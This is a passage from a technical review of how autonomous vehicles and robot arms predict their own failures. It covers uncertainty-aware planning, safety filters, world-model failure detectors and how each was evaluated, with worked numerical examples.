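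Seven seconds is more than three times the 2.1 s that a car at 20 m/s needs to brake, and it leaves time for a human to take over. The problem is false alarms, because if the predictor made one decision every ten seconds, a rate of 20% would mean a false alarm about every 50 s of safe driving. The lead time is also measured to the intervention, not to a crash. A driver who takes over early can make the event easier or harder to anticipate, depending on what prompted them. If drivers usually take over at roadworks, for example, the predictor can learn to recognise roadworks without learning whether the car could have handled them.

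*Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* uses more than 2,600 disengagements recorded over more than six months of test drives by BMW development vehicles. Its LSTM classifies whether a sequence of planned paths will end in a disengagement. In an analysis of true against false positives, it did more than 3% better than earlier methods that use similarly compact data. A car that keeps changing its plan may be in difficulty even when the road looks normal, and a camera-based predictor could miss this. TUM's late-fusion method can recognise only kinds of situations it has seen before, according to the university's announcement, *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*. An unfamiliar obstacle like the one in Lee and colleagues' simulator might therefore not trigger a warning.

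These predictors assess the course that the car is already on. *LaND* (2020) describes a network that can also compare alternatives. The current image sets the starting memory of an LSTM, which then processes a planned sequence of commands and outputs the probability of a disengagement at each step. A program can run the network on a plan to continue and a plan to turn, then choose the one with the lower risk. The LSTM doesn't generate a range of possible futures for each plan.

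Disengagements are rare, so *LaND* makes half of the sequences in each training batch end in one. If a disengagement comes before the end of the planning horizon, the program fills the remaining steps with random commands and further disengagement labels. The network can then train on the images just before a disengagement, which are the most informative.

The balanced batches make the predicted probabilities too high for ordinary driving. If one sequence in a hundred ends in a disengagement, an output of 90% corresponds to a true risk of about 8%. Correcting the probabilities doesn't change the ranking of plans, but an alarm set to sound at a 10% risk would need the corrected values.

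## Using forecast uncertainty to control moving robots

A controller that compares plans by their predicted risk can act on a forecast well before an alarm would sound. It can penalize plans more heavily as uncertainty and speed increase, so that it chooses slow plans where uncertainty is high. It can also keep a margin around each predicted position and widen it as the forecast becomes less certain, a method called constraint tightening. Alternatively, a safety filter can let a learned controller choose the actions and replace any that the filter predicts would lead to an unsafe state.

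All these methods fail if the forecast understates the uncertainty, because the robot then moves too fast or too close to a hazard. If the forecast overstates the uncertainty, the robot may brake unnecessarily, or its safety margins may fill the whole road and leave no permitted plan.

### Slowing down where the model is unsure

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) have robots learn to avoid obstacles by colliding with them, while trying to keep the collisions at low speed. Their network takes the current camera image and a planned sequence of commands, and predicts whether the robot will hit something during that sequence. Like the network in *LaND*, it predicts the event directly, without a rollout.

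The program trains an ensemble and also runs each network in it with dropout. Let f be a network's raw output, before the logistic function L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) turns it into a probability. The program computes a cautious collision probability

P̃ = L(mean of f + λ_s × standard deviation of f),

where λ_s sets the degree of caution. The cost of a plan is then

task cost + P̃ × λ_c v²,

where v is the robot's speed, λ_c is the weight on collisions, and the task cost grows as the robot departs from its target speed. The energy of a crash also grows with the square of the speed, so the second term is proportional to a pessimistic estimate of the expected crash energy.

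Kahn and colleagues measure the spread of the raw outputs before applying the logistic function, because the function shrinks differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, raw outputs of −8 and −4 become probabilities of 0.03% and 1.8%.

Suppose the mean output is −3, λ_s is 1, λ_c is 4, and the task cost is the squared difference between the robot's speed and a target of 1.2 m/s. If the collision probability doesn't depend on speed, the speed that minimizes the total cost is 1.2/(1 + 4P̃) m/s.

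| Standard deviation of f | Cautious probability P̃ | Cheapest speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.01 m/s |
| 1 | 12% | 0.81 m/s |
| 2 | 27% | 0.58 m/s |
| 3 | 50% | 0.40 m/s |

The mean output corresponds to a 5% collision probability in every row, so uncertainty alone accounts for the drop from 1.01 to 0.40 m/s.

Kahn and colleagues tested the method on three robots. At each decision, the planner compared a fixed set of plans, 190 for the quadrotors and 49 for the car, and the robot carried out the first command of the plan that scored best.

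| Robot | Setting | Target speed | Time between decisions | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | Simulation | 0.5 m/s | 0.2 s | 1.2 s |
| Quadrotor | Hardware | 1.6 m/s | 0.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Car, one tenth of full size | Hardware | 1.2 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 s |

In simulation, a quadrotor that ignored uncertainty learned to fly close to its target speed but collided at high speed while learning. Including the uncertainty reduced the speed of collisions during training. A large λ_s also slowed learning, and with the largest values the quadrotor never reached the best performance.

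To check whether general caution would have worked as well, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants from 0.1 to 10 worsened flying without making training safer, while a constant of 100 made training safer but greatly reduced performance. Raising the weight λ_c without including uncertainty didn't help either. One reason may be that a larger weight has little effect where the network is confidently wrong, because it multiplies a probability near zero.

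The real quadrotor had to fly around a single obstacle. With λ_s = 2 it had far fewer crashes than with λ_s = 0, especially at higher speeds, but it learned more slowly and its final performance was worse. A human pilot took over whenever a crash seemed imminent, and each takeover counted as a crash, so the counts depend partly on the pilot's judgement.

The real car hit obstacles at full speed when its controller failed to avoid them. Including the uncertainty term (λ_s = 1) cut the number of crashes above 0.6 m/s by 13% and left the car's driving speed about the same. By the end of training, the car completed almost 70% of its runs without a collision, with or without the term. The term may therefore have reduced high-speed crashes during training, but it did not make the final controller safer. Even the 13% reduction could be due to chance, because each setting had only two training experiments.

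Kahn and colleagues offer two explanations for the real quadrotor's poor final performance. The planner may have got stuck with a mediocre strategy because it does not actively look for better ones, or the uncertainty estimates may have been too pessimistic. These problems can reinforce each other, since a robot that avoids uncertain manoeuvres never collects the data that would make them less uncertain.

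Two decisions a second were enough for the robots because they moved at most 0.8 m between decisions. A car at 20 m/s would move 10 m between decisions and would need 2.1 s of warning to brake, slightly more than the longest horizon of 2 s. The real racing car that Manchingal and colleagues tested in 2025 also slowed down when its network's uncertainty was high, but that uncertainty applied only to the current image.

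### Margins that grow along the plan

A controller that tightens its constraints keeps obstacles out of the whole region the vehicle might occupy around its predicted position. Suppose a car has 1 m of room on either side of its lane centre, and the planner keeps a margin of two standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m, the planned path can stray up to 0.8 m from the centre. If it is 0.4 m, the path can stray only 0.2 m, and above 0.5 m no path satisfies the constraint. Uncertainty usually grows with the horizon, so the later steps of a plan tend to run out of room first.

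Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Based Predictive Control Method for Vehicle Lateral Control*, show this happening in a simulated lane change. Their controller plans with a simple vehicle model and learns how far the actual vehicle departs from it. They compared two ways of forecasting that error:

- One-step propagation fits a Gaussian process to the error after one step and carries the uncertainty forward through the vehicle model.
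- The multi-step method fits separate Gaussian processes for each number of steps ahead. Each takes the speed, the current state and the planned steering commands, and directly predicts the mean and standard deviation of the error at that step.

The simulation used half-second steps. At 1.5 s, the controller with one-step propagation tried to plan three steps ahead. Its margin for the third step was larger than the entire collision-free zone, which ruled out every steering sequence, and the controller failed. The multi-step controller completed the same path with the same settings. In another simulation, it changed lanes several times over 35 s to pass slower cars. The training speeds ranged from 15 to 30, but the paper gives no unit. The range would be 54 to 108 km/h if the unit is metres per second, or 24 to 48 km/h if it is miles per hour.

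Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri also used simulation to measure the excess uncertainty on an inverted pendulum, with eight steps of 0.1 s. The table compares the predicted and actual standard deviations, averaged over the eight steps.

| Method | Angle | Angular speed |
|---|---|---|
| One-step propagation | 14.9 times too large | 16.4 times too large |
| Multi-step Gaussian process | 1.06 times the actual value | 1.23 times the actual value |

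The multi-step method's nominal 95% intervals covered 95.9% of outcomes, so its narrower forecasts were not overconfident on this task.

This result seems to contradict the theory that propagation makes forecasts too narrow when it treats persistent errors as independent. Sensor noise may explain part of the difference. Suppose a car is parked, a model correctly predicts that it will stay still, and the position sensor's readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The measured forecast error then has a standard deviation of 0.1 m whether the model looks one step ahead or nine. A program that treats each one-step error as real movement adds up nine independent errors and predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 m. In an unstable system such as an inverted pendulum, the vehicle model also amplifies these imaginary movements at every step. Propagation can therefore make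 forecasts too narrow or too wide, depending on what causes the one-step errors.

The lane-change result shows that wide margins can block a plan, but it does not show that the narrow ones are safe, because the coverage figures come from the pendulum. To keep the amount of data manageable, Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri also left out steering that alternates erratically between left and right, so the training data contain only smooth lane changes. An emergency swerve around an obstacle could require steering unlike any in the data, and the margins would then be least reliable.

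The margins and the planned steering also depend on each other, so the controller has to work them out iteratively. It starts from a reference plan, computes its margins, finds the best plan within them, and repeats with the new plan until little changes. Zakeri and Hom Chaudhuri argue that this converges because the margins change only by a limited amount each time, so the previous plan remains permitted. But a plan along the edge of the permitted zone can become forbidden if the margin grows even slightly.

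The controller also failed partly because it could choose only the steering, while its speed was set externally. Kahn and colleagues' robots could slow down when uncertainty was high, but this controller could not slow down when its margins filled the zone.

### Treating unfamiliar predictions as failures

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents UNISafe, a filter that works with a latent world model. A classifier assigns each predicted code z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the code represents a known failure such as a collision.

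Such a filter can miss a danger when the world model predicts the wrong future. In one of Seo and colleagues' examples, a simulated car drives into a forbidden area that it never entered in the training data. The model predicts that the car will suddenly jump to a safe position, so the classifier detects no danger. A check for unfamiliar codes would also miss the problem, because the predicted code looks familiar. UNISafe therefore checks whether the step from one code to the next is familiar, given the action.

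An ensemble of networks predicts the next code, and each network gives a mean and a variance. UNISafe's measure of their disagreement, u, has the same form as the mutual information that Michelmore and colleagues used, but with a version of entropy that is easy to calculate for Gaussians. For two networks whose means differ by d and whose predicted noise has the same standard deviation σ, this becomes

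u = ln[2 / (1 + e^(−d²/4σ²))].

If the networks disagree by 0.2 m and both predict noise of 0.1 m, u is 0.38. If both instead predict noise of 0.4 m, u is only 0.03, because the same disagreement is less significant when the noise is larger. The variance between the two means is the same in both cases. The drawback is that u can be low despite an important disagreement if a network predicts too much noise on an unfamiliar input.

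A step counts as an out-of-distribution failure when u exceeds a threshold ε. The filter combines this with known failures in a single margin,

m = min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the robot is in a known failure or has taken a step that the model can't predict reliably.

Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction on held-out runs. They find the level that a chosen share of each run's u values stay below, then set ε to a high quantile of these levels across runs. This limits false alarms in new runs that resemble the training data. It can't guarantee that the filter catches any given share of unfamiliar steps, because there are no examples of them to calibrate on.

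#### Finding the point of no return

A robot can be doomed before its margin turns negative. A car 8 m from a wall at 10 m/s hasn't crashed, but at 5 m/s² it needs 10 m of braking distance. Reachability analysis finds such states. Apart from a discount factor that helps with training, it solves

V(z) = min{m, highest V of the next state over all available actions}.

V is the lowest margin the robot would encounter if it took the best possible action at every step. If V is negative, the robot can no longer avoid a failure.

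The same calculation applies if the car is approaching a stretch of road that the world model can't predict, instead of a wall. V turns negative while the car is still on familiar road, once it is too close to stop or turn away. This sign change warns that the car is heading into a situation its model doesn't know. The warning comes from high uncertainty in the predicted states. It needs no fixed horizon, because the car's ability to brake or turn determines how early the warning must come. But as with the unfamiliar tunnel, the world model may predict ordinary road instead, and V then stays positive.

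A learning program estimates V and trains a fallback controller inside the world model before the robot is used. While the robot runs, the filter predicts the next code under the proposed action and switches to the fallback if V at that code is at or below a small threshold. This takes much less computation than generating hundreds of rollouts at every decision.

#### Tests on a simulated car and a robot arm

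The simulated car moved at a constant 1 m/s with 20 decisions a second. The training data consisted of 1,000 runs that never entered the forbidden area, so the filter could detect the danger only from uncertainty. The table shows how well V classified the car's possible states.

| Threshold | Safe states identified | Unsafe states identified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 below the calibrated value | 85% | 96% |
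| Calibrated | 93% | 95% |
| 0.3 above the calibrated value | 98% | 43% |

Raising the threshold made the filter miss more than half of the unsafe states, while lowering it by the same amount increased the share of safe states it rejected from 7% to 15%.

The task suited the method because the forbidden area was exactly the area without training data. On real roads, familiar places can be dangerous too. A filter trained this way would also keep a vehicle out of any street its model couldn't predict, even though unfamiliar streets are often safe.

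In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle of three stacked blocks without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions. COMBO, an existing method, makes learning from recorded data more conservative but does not identify unfamiliar steps as failures.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
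| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| UNISafe with variance between means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding out-of-distribution failures to the known ones cut the failure rate from 30% to 20%, though UNISafe also intervened about five times as often. The extra interventions alone don't seem to explain the improvement, because COMBO overrode even more actions and its failure rate was the same as with no filter.

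The variant that used the variance between the networks' means had the fewest failures of any filter in the table, slightly fewer than the main version. However, it ran out of time in 28% of attempts and succeeded less often than the arm did without a filter.

UNISafe helped a human operator use a real robot arm to remove blocks from a Jenga tower. Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had made the tower collapse, and UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter that recognised only known failures. These tests are limited evidence for fast vehicles, because an arm can often stop and hold its position, but a car's fallback has to work while the car is still moving.

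Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while it runs. The unfamiliar obstacle in Lee and colleagues' simulator violates that assumption. The ensemble is also separate from the world model, so disagreement among its members may not reflect the world model's errors.

### Planning an escape at every decision

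The group that developed Infoprop used a different kind of filter in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026). Their filter, UPSi, searches for a new plan at every decision. The plan's first action should be as close as possible to the one that the learned controller proposes, and the plan must meet three conditions:

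1. Every state the robot might reach is safe.
2. The model is sufficiently certain at every step.
3. The plan ends in a region where the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

If the learned controller's action can begin such a plan, the filter leaves it unchanged.

UPSi predicts the states that the robot might reach by following the ensemble's average prediction and surrounding it with an ellipsoid. The ellipsoid grows by the linear rule for propagating covariance, with an allowance for linearization error. Like Infoprop's rollouts, it represents only noise and leaves out uncertainty about the model itself.

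The certainty condition covers this gap. UPSi requires Infoprop's ratio K to stay above a limit. K falls from one towards zero as the networks' disagreement grows relative to the noise they predict. With a limit of 0.9, the disagreement can be at most a third of the predicted noise, measured in standard deviations. Like UNISafe's u, K can hide a disagreement if the networks predict too much noise on an unfamiliar input.

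Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the ellipsoids contain every state the real system can reach if the model is unbiased and doesn't underestimate the noise wherever K is high enough. In a simulation of a pole on a cart, the ellipsoids contained the reachable states estimated from 100,000 runs. For the main experiments, they dropped the allowance for curvature, checked certainty only along the average prediction, and let the program violate constraints at a heavy penalty. They acknowledge that these simplifications break the formal guarantees.

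All the main experiments were simulations. In one, a drone had to climb from 0.5 to 1 m without tilting more than 10°, which doesn't test fast flight. The table compares UPSi with XMPSC, an earlier filter that also uses an ensemble but has no certainty condition. The ranges cover repeated experiments.

| Task | Steps with no plan, UPSi | Steps with no plan, XMPSC | Actions changed by UPSi | Time per UPSi plan |
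|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.04% | 0.56% | 11–52% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart and pole | 0.75% | 7.15% | 46–96% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Drone | 0.42% | 0.65% | 81–100% | 10–26 s |

With UPSi, the robots broke the safety limits less often than with XMPSC on all three tasks, and they performed about as well as they did without a filter. UPSi changed nearly every action the drone took without ruining its performance, probably because many of the changes were small.

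The drone's ellipsoid contained only 40% of the predicted probability, but it still extended 3.2 standard deviations either way along any single dimension, such as the roll angle. The drone's state has 12 dimensions, and most of the probability outside the ellipsoid comes from small deviations in several of them at once.

Slow computation is the main obstacle to using UPSi on a vehicle. At best, UPSi could make about 25 decisions a second for the pendulum. For the drone, each plan took at least 10 s, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 200 m. Frauenknecht and colleagues also name slow planning as the main limitation, and they have not yet tested UPSi on hardware. They cite real-world successes with predictive filters in 2025, but those filters used engineering models of the robot instead of learned ones.

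### The price of too much caution

A controller needs a rule for when it has no permitted plan. UPSi continues with the remaining steps of the last plan that met its conditions. That plan had 9 to 15 steps in the experiments, and if the filter hasn't found a new one by the time it runs out, the learned controller's action is applied unchecked. A filter so cautious that it keeps rejecting new plans can therefore end up providing no protection. A car could brake instead, but it may not have room to stop, and hard braking in fast traffic can cause a rear-end collision.

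Ignoring future corrections is one common source of excess caution. A forecast that fixes all steering commands in advance lets deviations accumulate, although the real controller will correct many of them. In the earlier scalar example, correcting a tenth of the deviation at each step halved the spread after 20 steps. UPSi allows for such corrections in its theory but leaves them out of its experiments for simplicity. Including them reduces the margins only if the corrections work, and on ice steering may have little effect.

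Another option is to give uncertain predictions less weight without ruling out any plan. *ELVIS*, by Du, Song and colleagues, does this in a planner that uses a latent world model. Several networks estimate the value of each predicted state. Where their average estimate plus a multiple of their disagreement is high, the planner relies more on the average and less on the rewards predicted further ahead. This isn't a safety measure, because the later rewards also lose weight at promising states on which the networks agree, so a crash predicted after such a state counts for less. The group used the planner on a real robot that sprayed sand with its camera view partly blocked, not on a fast vehicle.

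How much speed a car loses to overstated uncertainty depends on how the uncertainty grows over the forecast. Suppose a planner requires every plan to end with the car at rest in its lane, with 1 m of room on either side and a margin of two standard deviations. If the car is forecast to have an unknown but constant sideways drift with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s, the margin reaches 1 m after 1 s. With a delay of 0.1 s and braking of 5 m/s², the car can stop within that time only if it is travelling at 4.5 m/s or less. If the true standard deviation of the drift is 0.125 m/s, the margin takes 4 s to reach 1 m, and the car can safely travel at 19.5 m/s. Overstating the standard deviation by a factor of four therefore reduces the car's speed by more than three quarters, and driving at 4.5 m/s is itself hazardous on a road where other traffic moves at 20 m/s.

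## World-model failure detectors in robot manipulation

Recent tests of failure prediction come largely from robot arms, which fail often and usually do little damage. If an arm drops a book, the experimenter puts it back and starts again. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran one learned controller 50 times on each of ten simulated tabletop tasks, and the controller failed in 235 of the 500 runs. Collecting as many failures from a car that crashes once every ten hours would take 2,350 hours of driving.

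Many of the tasks are also long. One, in which a simulated robot takes two hot dogs out of a refrigerator and cooks them in a microwave, lasts nearly 10,000 simulation steps. A failed grasp near the beginning can decide the outcome thousands of steps before the run ends, so even a slow detector has time to detect it.

Producing failures on a real robot can endanger the robot and its surroundings, as Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*. Researchers therefore stage or simulate many failures. In *MAIA*, Qiao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,852 runs of a real arm. Something goes wrong in 1,817 of them, but human operators produced many of those errors on purpose. According to the comparison of data sets in *MAIA*, the one used for *Guardian* (2025) contains no failures from a real robot.

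### What does not carry over to fast vehicles

A robot arm moves slowly and can usually stop almost at once and hold its position, so a warning a few tenths of a second ahead may be enough. A car at 20 m/s needs 2.1 s of warning to stop before it reaches an obstacle. False alarms are also less serious for an arm because it only pauses, while a car that brakes hard needlessly can be hit from behind.

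Slow movement also leaves more time to compute. Foresight, Zhang and colleagues' detector, takes 184 ms per prediction on a data-centre graphics processor. A car at 20 m/s travels 3.7 m in that time. The delay is less than a tenth of the 2.1 s, but Foresight runs only when the controller makes a new plan, which in one set-up is every 16 control steps. Qiao and colleagues' arm carries out 20 actions while its computer works out the next plan. Those actions take two thirds of a second, in which the car would travel 13 m. Zhang and colleagues name computing time as a limitation for agile tasks.

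### Novelty and action entropy without a world model

FIPER, the detector by Römer and colleagues, monitors controllers that draw a short sequence of future actions at random from a learned distribution. It needs neither a world model nor examples of failure:

1. It measures how unfamiliar the camera image is. One network with fixed random weights turns the encoded image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on images from successful runs. On unfamiliar images, the two outputs differ more.
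2. It draws a batch of action sequences for the same image, sorts the actions at each future step into bins and adds up their entropies.
3. It sums each score over a sliding window of recent decisions.
4. It raises an alarm when both sums exceed their thresholds, which come from 50 successful runs in simulation or 10 on a real robot.

Entropy has an advantage over variance when several plans would work, because variance can be higher for plans split between two clear options than for plans spread evenly. Suppose half of the sampled plans pass 10 cm to the left of a cup and half pass 10 cm to the right. The variance is 100 cm², but the entropy is only one bit, because the plans fall into two bins. If the plans instead spread evenly across the same 20 cm and fill 16 bins, the variance drops to about 33 cm² and the entropy rises to four bits.

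The sampled actions extend several steps into the future, but FIPER doesn't predict the states they would lead to. Both of its scores therefore measure one-step uncertainty.

Römer and colleagues tested it on three simulated tasks with blocks and two real-world tasks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They caused failures by changing, for example, the block size or the chair's starting position. The table shows averages over the five tasks. Detection time is the time from the start of the run to detection, as a share of the longest permitted run.

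| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 0.47 |
| Both scores, simpler time-varying threshold | 91% | 35% | 0.30 |
| Either score, conformal constant | 93% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Either score, simpler time-varying threshold | 100% | 95% | 0.02 |

Rules that warn earlier also raise more false alarms, and the fastest rule flags nearly every run. Römer and colleagues recommend the version in the second row, which has an average accuracy of 78% over failures and successes. It was more accurate than the four earlier detectors they tested, but it would interrupt a third of the runs that would otherwise succeed. They had aimed for false alarms in 1% to 10% of successful runs. The simpler threshold has no false-alarm guarantee. The conformal band has one, but it covers only successes under familiar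 conditions, and the test also included successes with altered objects.

Detection time is measured from the start of the run rather than back from the failure, so a value of 0.30 doesn't show that the alarm came before the robot's decisive mistake. An oversized block is also in view from the first frame, so, as with SelfOracle in the fog, an early alarm may be a response to the altered conditions.

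### Uncertainty about the next compressed image

Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, also train without failure examples, but they use a world model. NVIDIA's Cosmos Tokenizer, a pretrained network, compresses the images from a two-armed robot's gripper cameras. A small model, trained only on successful runs, takes the recent images, joint measurements and commands and predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the next compressed image. The detector raises an alarm when the average of these standard deviations, smoothed over 50 steps, exceeds a conformal threshold calibrated on other successful runs.

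During training, the model learns to predict up to 32 steps ahead from its own earlier predictions. But the alarm uses only the model's uncertainty about the next state, so it too relies on a one-step estimate.

The robot handled cables in a data centre while a technician steered it from more than 7,000 miles away, and most failures were dropped cables. The detector caught 95% of failures and raised false alarms in 12% of successful runs, for an overall accuracy of 92.0%. These figures are averages over 32 ways of choosing the calibration runs, but the test set held only nine failures and seven successes. Another detector, which measures how unusual the compressed images are, caught 91% of failures, a difference of about a third of one failed run.

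In the one failure Ward and colleagues describe in detail, uncertainty climbed steeply while the grippers still held the cable, and then the robot dropped it. By then the robot was already pulling on a plugged-in cable. Uncertainty had also risen when the gripper approached a cable and during abandoned attempts to grab it, neither of which was a failure. Ward and colleagues did not measure lead times across the test set.

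Chua and colleagues warned that a predicted standard deviation may not rise in an unfamiliar situation. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and concluded more generally that signals a model computes about itself are the easiest to obtain but are only indirectly related to how well the task is going.

### Classifiers that read predicted states

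Foresight learns from failed runs as well as successful ones. Each time the controller proposes a sequence of actions, a world model predicts a compressed representation of the scene under those actions. A Transformer then takes all the predictions made since the start of the run and outputs a failure score. The alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold that changes over the run. Zhang and colleagues calibrate this threshold on successful runs.

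Zhang and colleagues label each run only with its final outcome, so every step of a failed run counts as a failure, even before anything has gone wrong. Training on these labels is a reasonable way to learn the martingale Mₖ described earlier, the probability of eventual failure given the observations so far. They also weight the steps to encourage early detection, which may make the scores differ from the true probabilities.

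The table shows the area under the curve of true against false positives, where chance is 0.5. The last column gives the best result among detectors without a world model.

| Simulated tasks | Average steps in a successful run | Foresight | Best without a world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 253 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| ManiSkill-Long | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

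World-model features gave only a small advantage, and only on the longest tasks. The advantage looks larger in balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged. On BEHAVIOR-1K, Foresight reached 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the best competing method. Zhang and colleagues set Foresight's threshold at a nominal false-alarm rate of 20% of successful runs because that gave the best cross-validated score, and they chose the competing methods' thresholds in the same way.

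On real arms, Foresight scored between 0.79 and 0.93, depending on the controller. But a detector trained on the ACT controller scored only 0.56 on π0.5, while one trained on π0.5 scored 0.94 on ACT. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes. If it misses a toy lion, it may pick up the banana and then come back for the lion. A detector trained only on runs in which a missed lion meant failure will raise a false alarm.

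They report no lead times. In their examples of correct alarms, the robot drops a book or fails to grasp a hot dog, and the alarm sounds before the run ends but possibly after the mistake.

*FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains even less. It leaves a pretrained world model unchanged and fits a readout with 33,985 parameters that turns the predictor's internal state, taken just before the output, into a failure score. The readout adds only 0.23 ms once the world model has run. The reported risk is the highest score so far, so it cannot fall after a brief spike.

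In tests on 350 runs of seven simulated tasks, the area under the curve was 0.857. Pei and colleagues cut all runs of a task to the same length before scoring them. Otherwise a detector could recognise failures by their duration, because a robot that never finishes keeps going until time runs out. Römer and colleagues saw this happen with a rival score that adds up over the whole run. It detected failures very late, mostly because failed runs last longer. Foresight takes the highest score over the run, which also gives longer runs more chances to look like failures.

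### Warnings before the failure begins

Only Qiao and colleagues distinguish prediction from late detection. They had people label every video frame as normal or anomalous, which establishes when a problem, such as a plug jamming in its socket, begins. Their detector, MAIA, uses a world model to predict images and forces for the next 50 steps, or 1.7 s, from recent images, forces measured at the wrist and the planned actions. A second network uses these predictions to estimate the probability of an anomaly in that period.

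An anomaly counts as anticipated if a warning starts within the 50 steps before it and continues until it begins. An alarm that is always on gets no credit under this rule. The table gives results for the 13 tasks in the training data. Balanced accuracy here is measured over short time windows, and the median lead time covers only anticipated anomalies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Anomalies anticipated | Median lead time |
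|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the images | 0.62 | 15% | 0.53 s |
| Classifier on the controller's internal state | 0.72 | 18% | 0.63 s |
| Estimate of task progress | 0.52 | 35% | 0.63 s |
| World model trained one step ahead | 0.70 | 24% | 0.59 s |
| MAIA | 0.77 | 46% | 0.93 s |

The classifier in the second row had nearly the same balanced accuracy as MAIA but anticipated fewer than one anomaly in five. Accuracy can therefore be a misleading measure of early warning. A window counts as positive even when the anomaly is already under way, so a detector can score well by recognising anomalies that have already begun.

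MAIA's lead time of 0.93 s would be enough for a car to brake to a stop from about 8 m/s. But MAIA gave no advance warning for more than half of the anomalies. In a task with this average rate, the median lead time would be zero if misses were counted as zero. After training on ten runs of each of five new tasks, MAIA anticipated 41% of anomalies, with a median lead time of 0.84 s. The methods used different alarm thresholds, so the table doesn't compare them at equal false-alarm rates.

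The forecasts also helped choose actions. Qiao and colleagues had a controller propose eight action sequences at a time, and the robot carried out the one with the lowest predicted risk. The success rate across 18 tasks rose from 52.6% to 61.5%. Each method had 540 runs, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Wiping improved most, from 46.7% to 66.7%, while plug insertion stayed at 63.3%. A detector that only recognises current problems could not have ranked the sequences, because all eight start from the same situation.

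### What the predicted future adds

An experimenter can measure how much forecasting contributes by removing the predicted future and keeping everything else. Pei and colleagues came closest to this test by training the same kind of readout at three points in the world model. The area under the curve was 0.831 on the predictor's input (before any prediction), 0.824 halfway through the predictor, and 0.857 at the end.

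The predictor thus adds less than 0.03. With 350 runs, each of these scores has a standard error of about 0.02, although the difference is somewhat more certain because all three scores come from the same runs. The gain may also have little to do with forecasting, because the predictor's layers process the input further, and a readout this small benefits from any processing that makes the relevant information easier to extract.

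Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Foresight that still predicts future states but has no memory, so it evaluates each predicted state alone. On real arms, its scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.59, close to chance. On the short LIBERO-Long tasks, it scored 0.88, almost as well as the full version. A record of what the robot has done so far therefore matters a great deal on longer tasks, and a forecast of the next few actions can't replace it. For example, if a cup is standing on a table, the robot may not have tried to lift it yet, or it may have just tried and failed.

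The MAIA ablations remove inputs but keep the forecast. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.765 to 0.665 without measured and predicted forces. Removing the planned actions as well gave 0.689, so the actions did not help without force data. When a robot wipes a surface, the same movement can press on it or pass just above it, and the images hardly differ. As with hidden road grip in the earlier cases, the observations are the limit, and a better sensor helped more than knowing the plan.

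### Imagined futures that leave out the failure

A detector can make use of a world model's internal state even when the model's rollouts are wrong, whereas an alarm that counts crashes among those rollouts needs them to be accurate. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the failures of robot controllers. They ran each controller inside the world model, which generates the next images in response to the controller's actions, and compared the results with runs of the same controller in a conventional simulator or on a real humanoid robot.

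The benchmark asks how, when and under what conditions a controller fails:

- **How:** A robot collecting laundry may grasp a cloth and drop it, while the generated video shows it reaching for the basket instead. The first is an error of execution and the second an error of planning. On 20 simulated two-armed tasks, the average error in the predicted frequencies of these two types was between 16 and 34 percentage points, depending on the model.
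- **When:** The real failure may come while the robot puts the cloth down, and the imagined one while it carries it. In all seven models, the stages at which different controllers failed corresponded only weakly to the true ones. This includes the model that best predicted their overall success rates.
- **At what boundary:** Moving the basket a little may make a controller fail, while the model still predicts success. In 95.2% of tests on such boundaries, the models understated the change in success rate.

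To be useful for an alarm, a forecast must predict the stage at which a failure will occur and the conditions in which the controller begins to fail. If it predicts the wrong stage, the alarm's lead time will be wrong, and if it misses those conditions, the alarm will give no warning in them.

The 95.2% figure somewhat overstates the problem. The benchmark uses pairs of nearby conditions where the true success rate drops from one to the other, so a model that predicts the drop a few centimetres too far along also counts as understating it. The generated runs also cover whole tasks, which lets errors accumulate, while an alarm may need to predict only the next two seconds.

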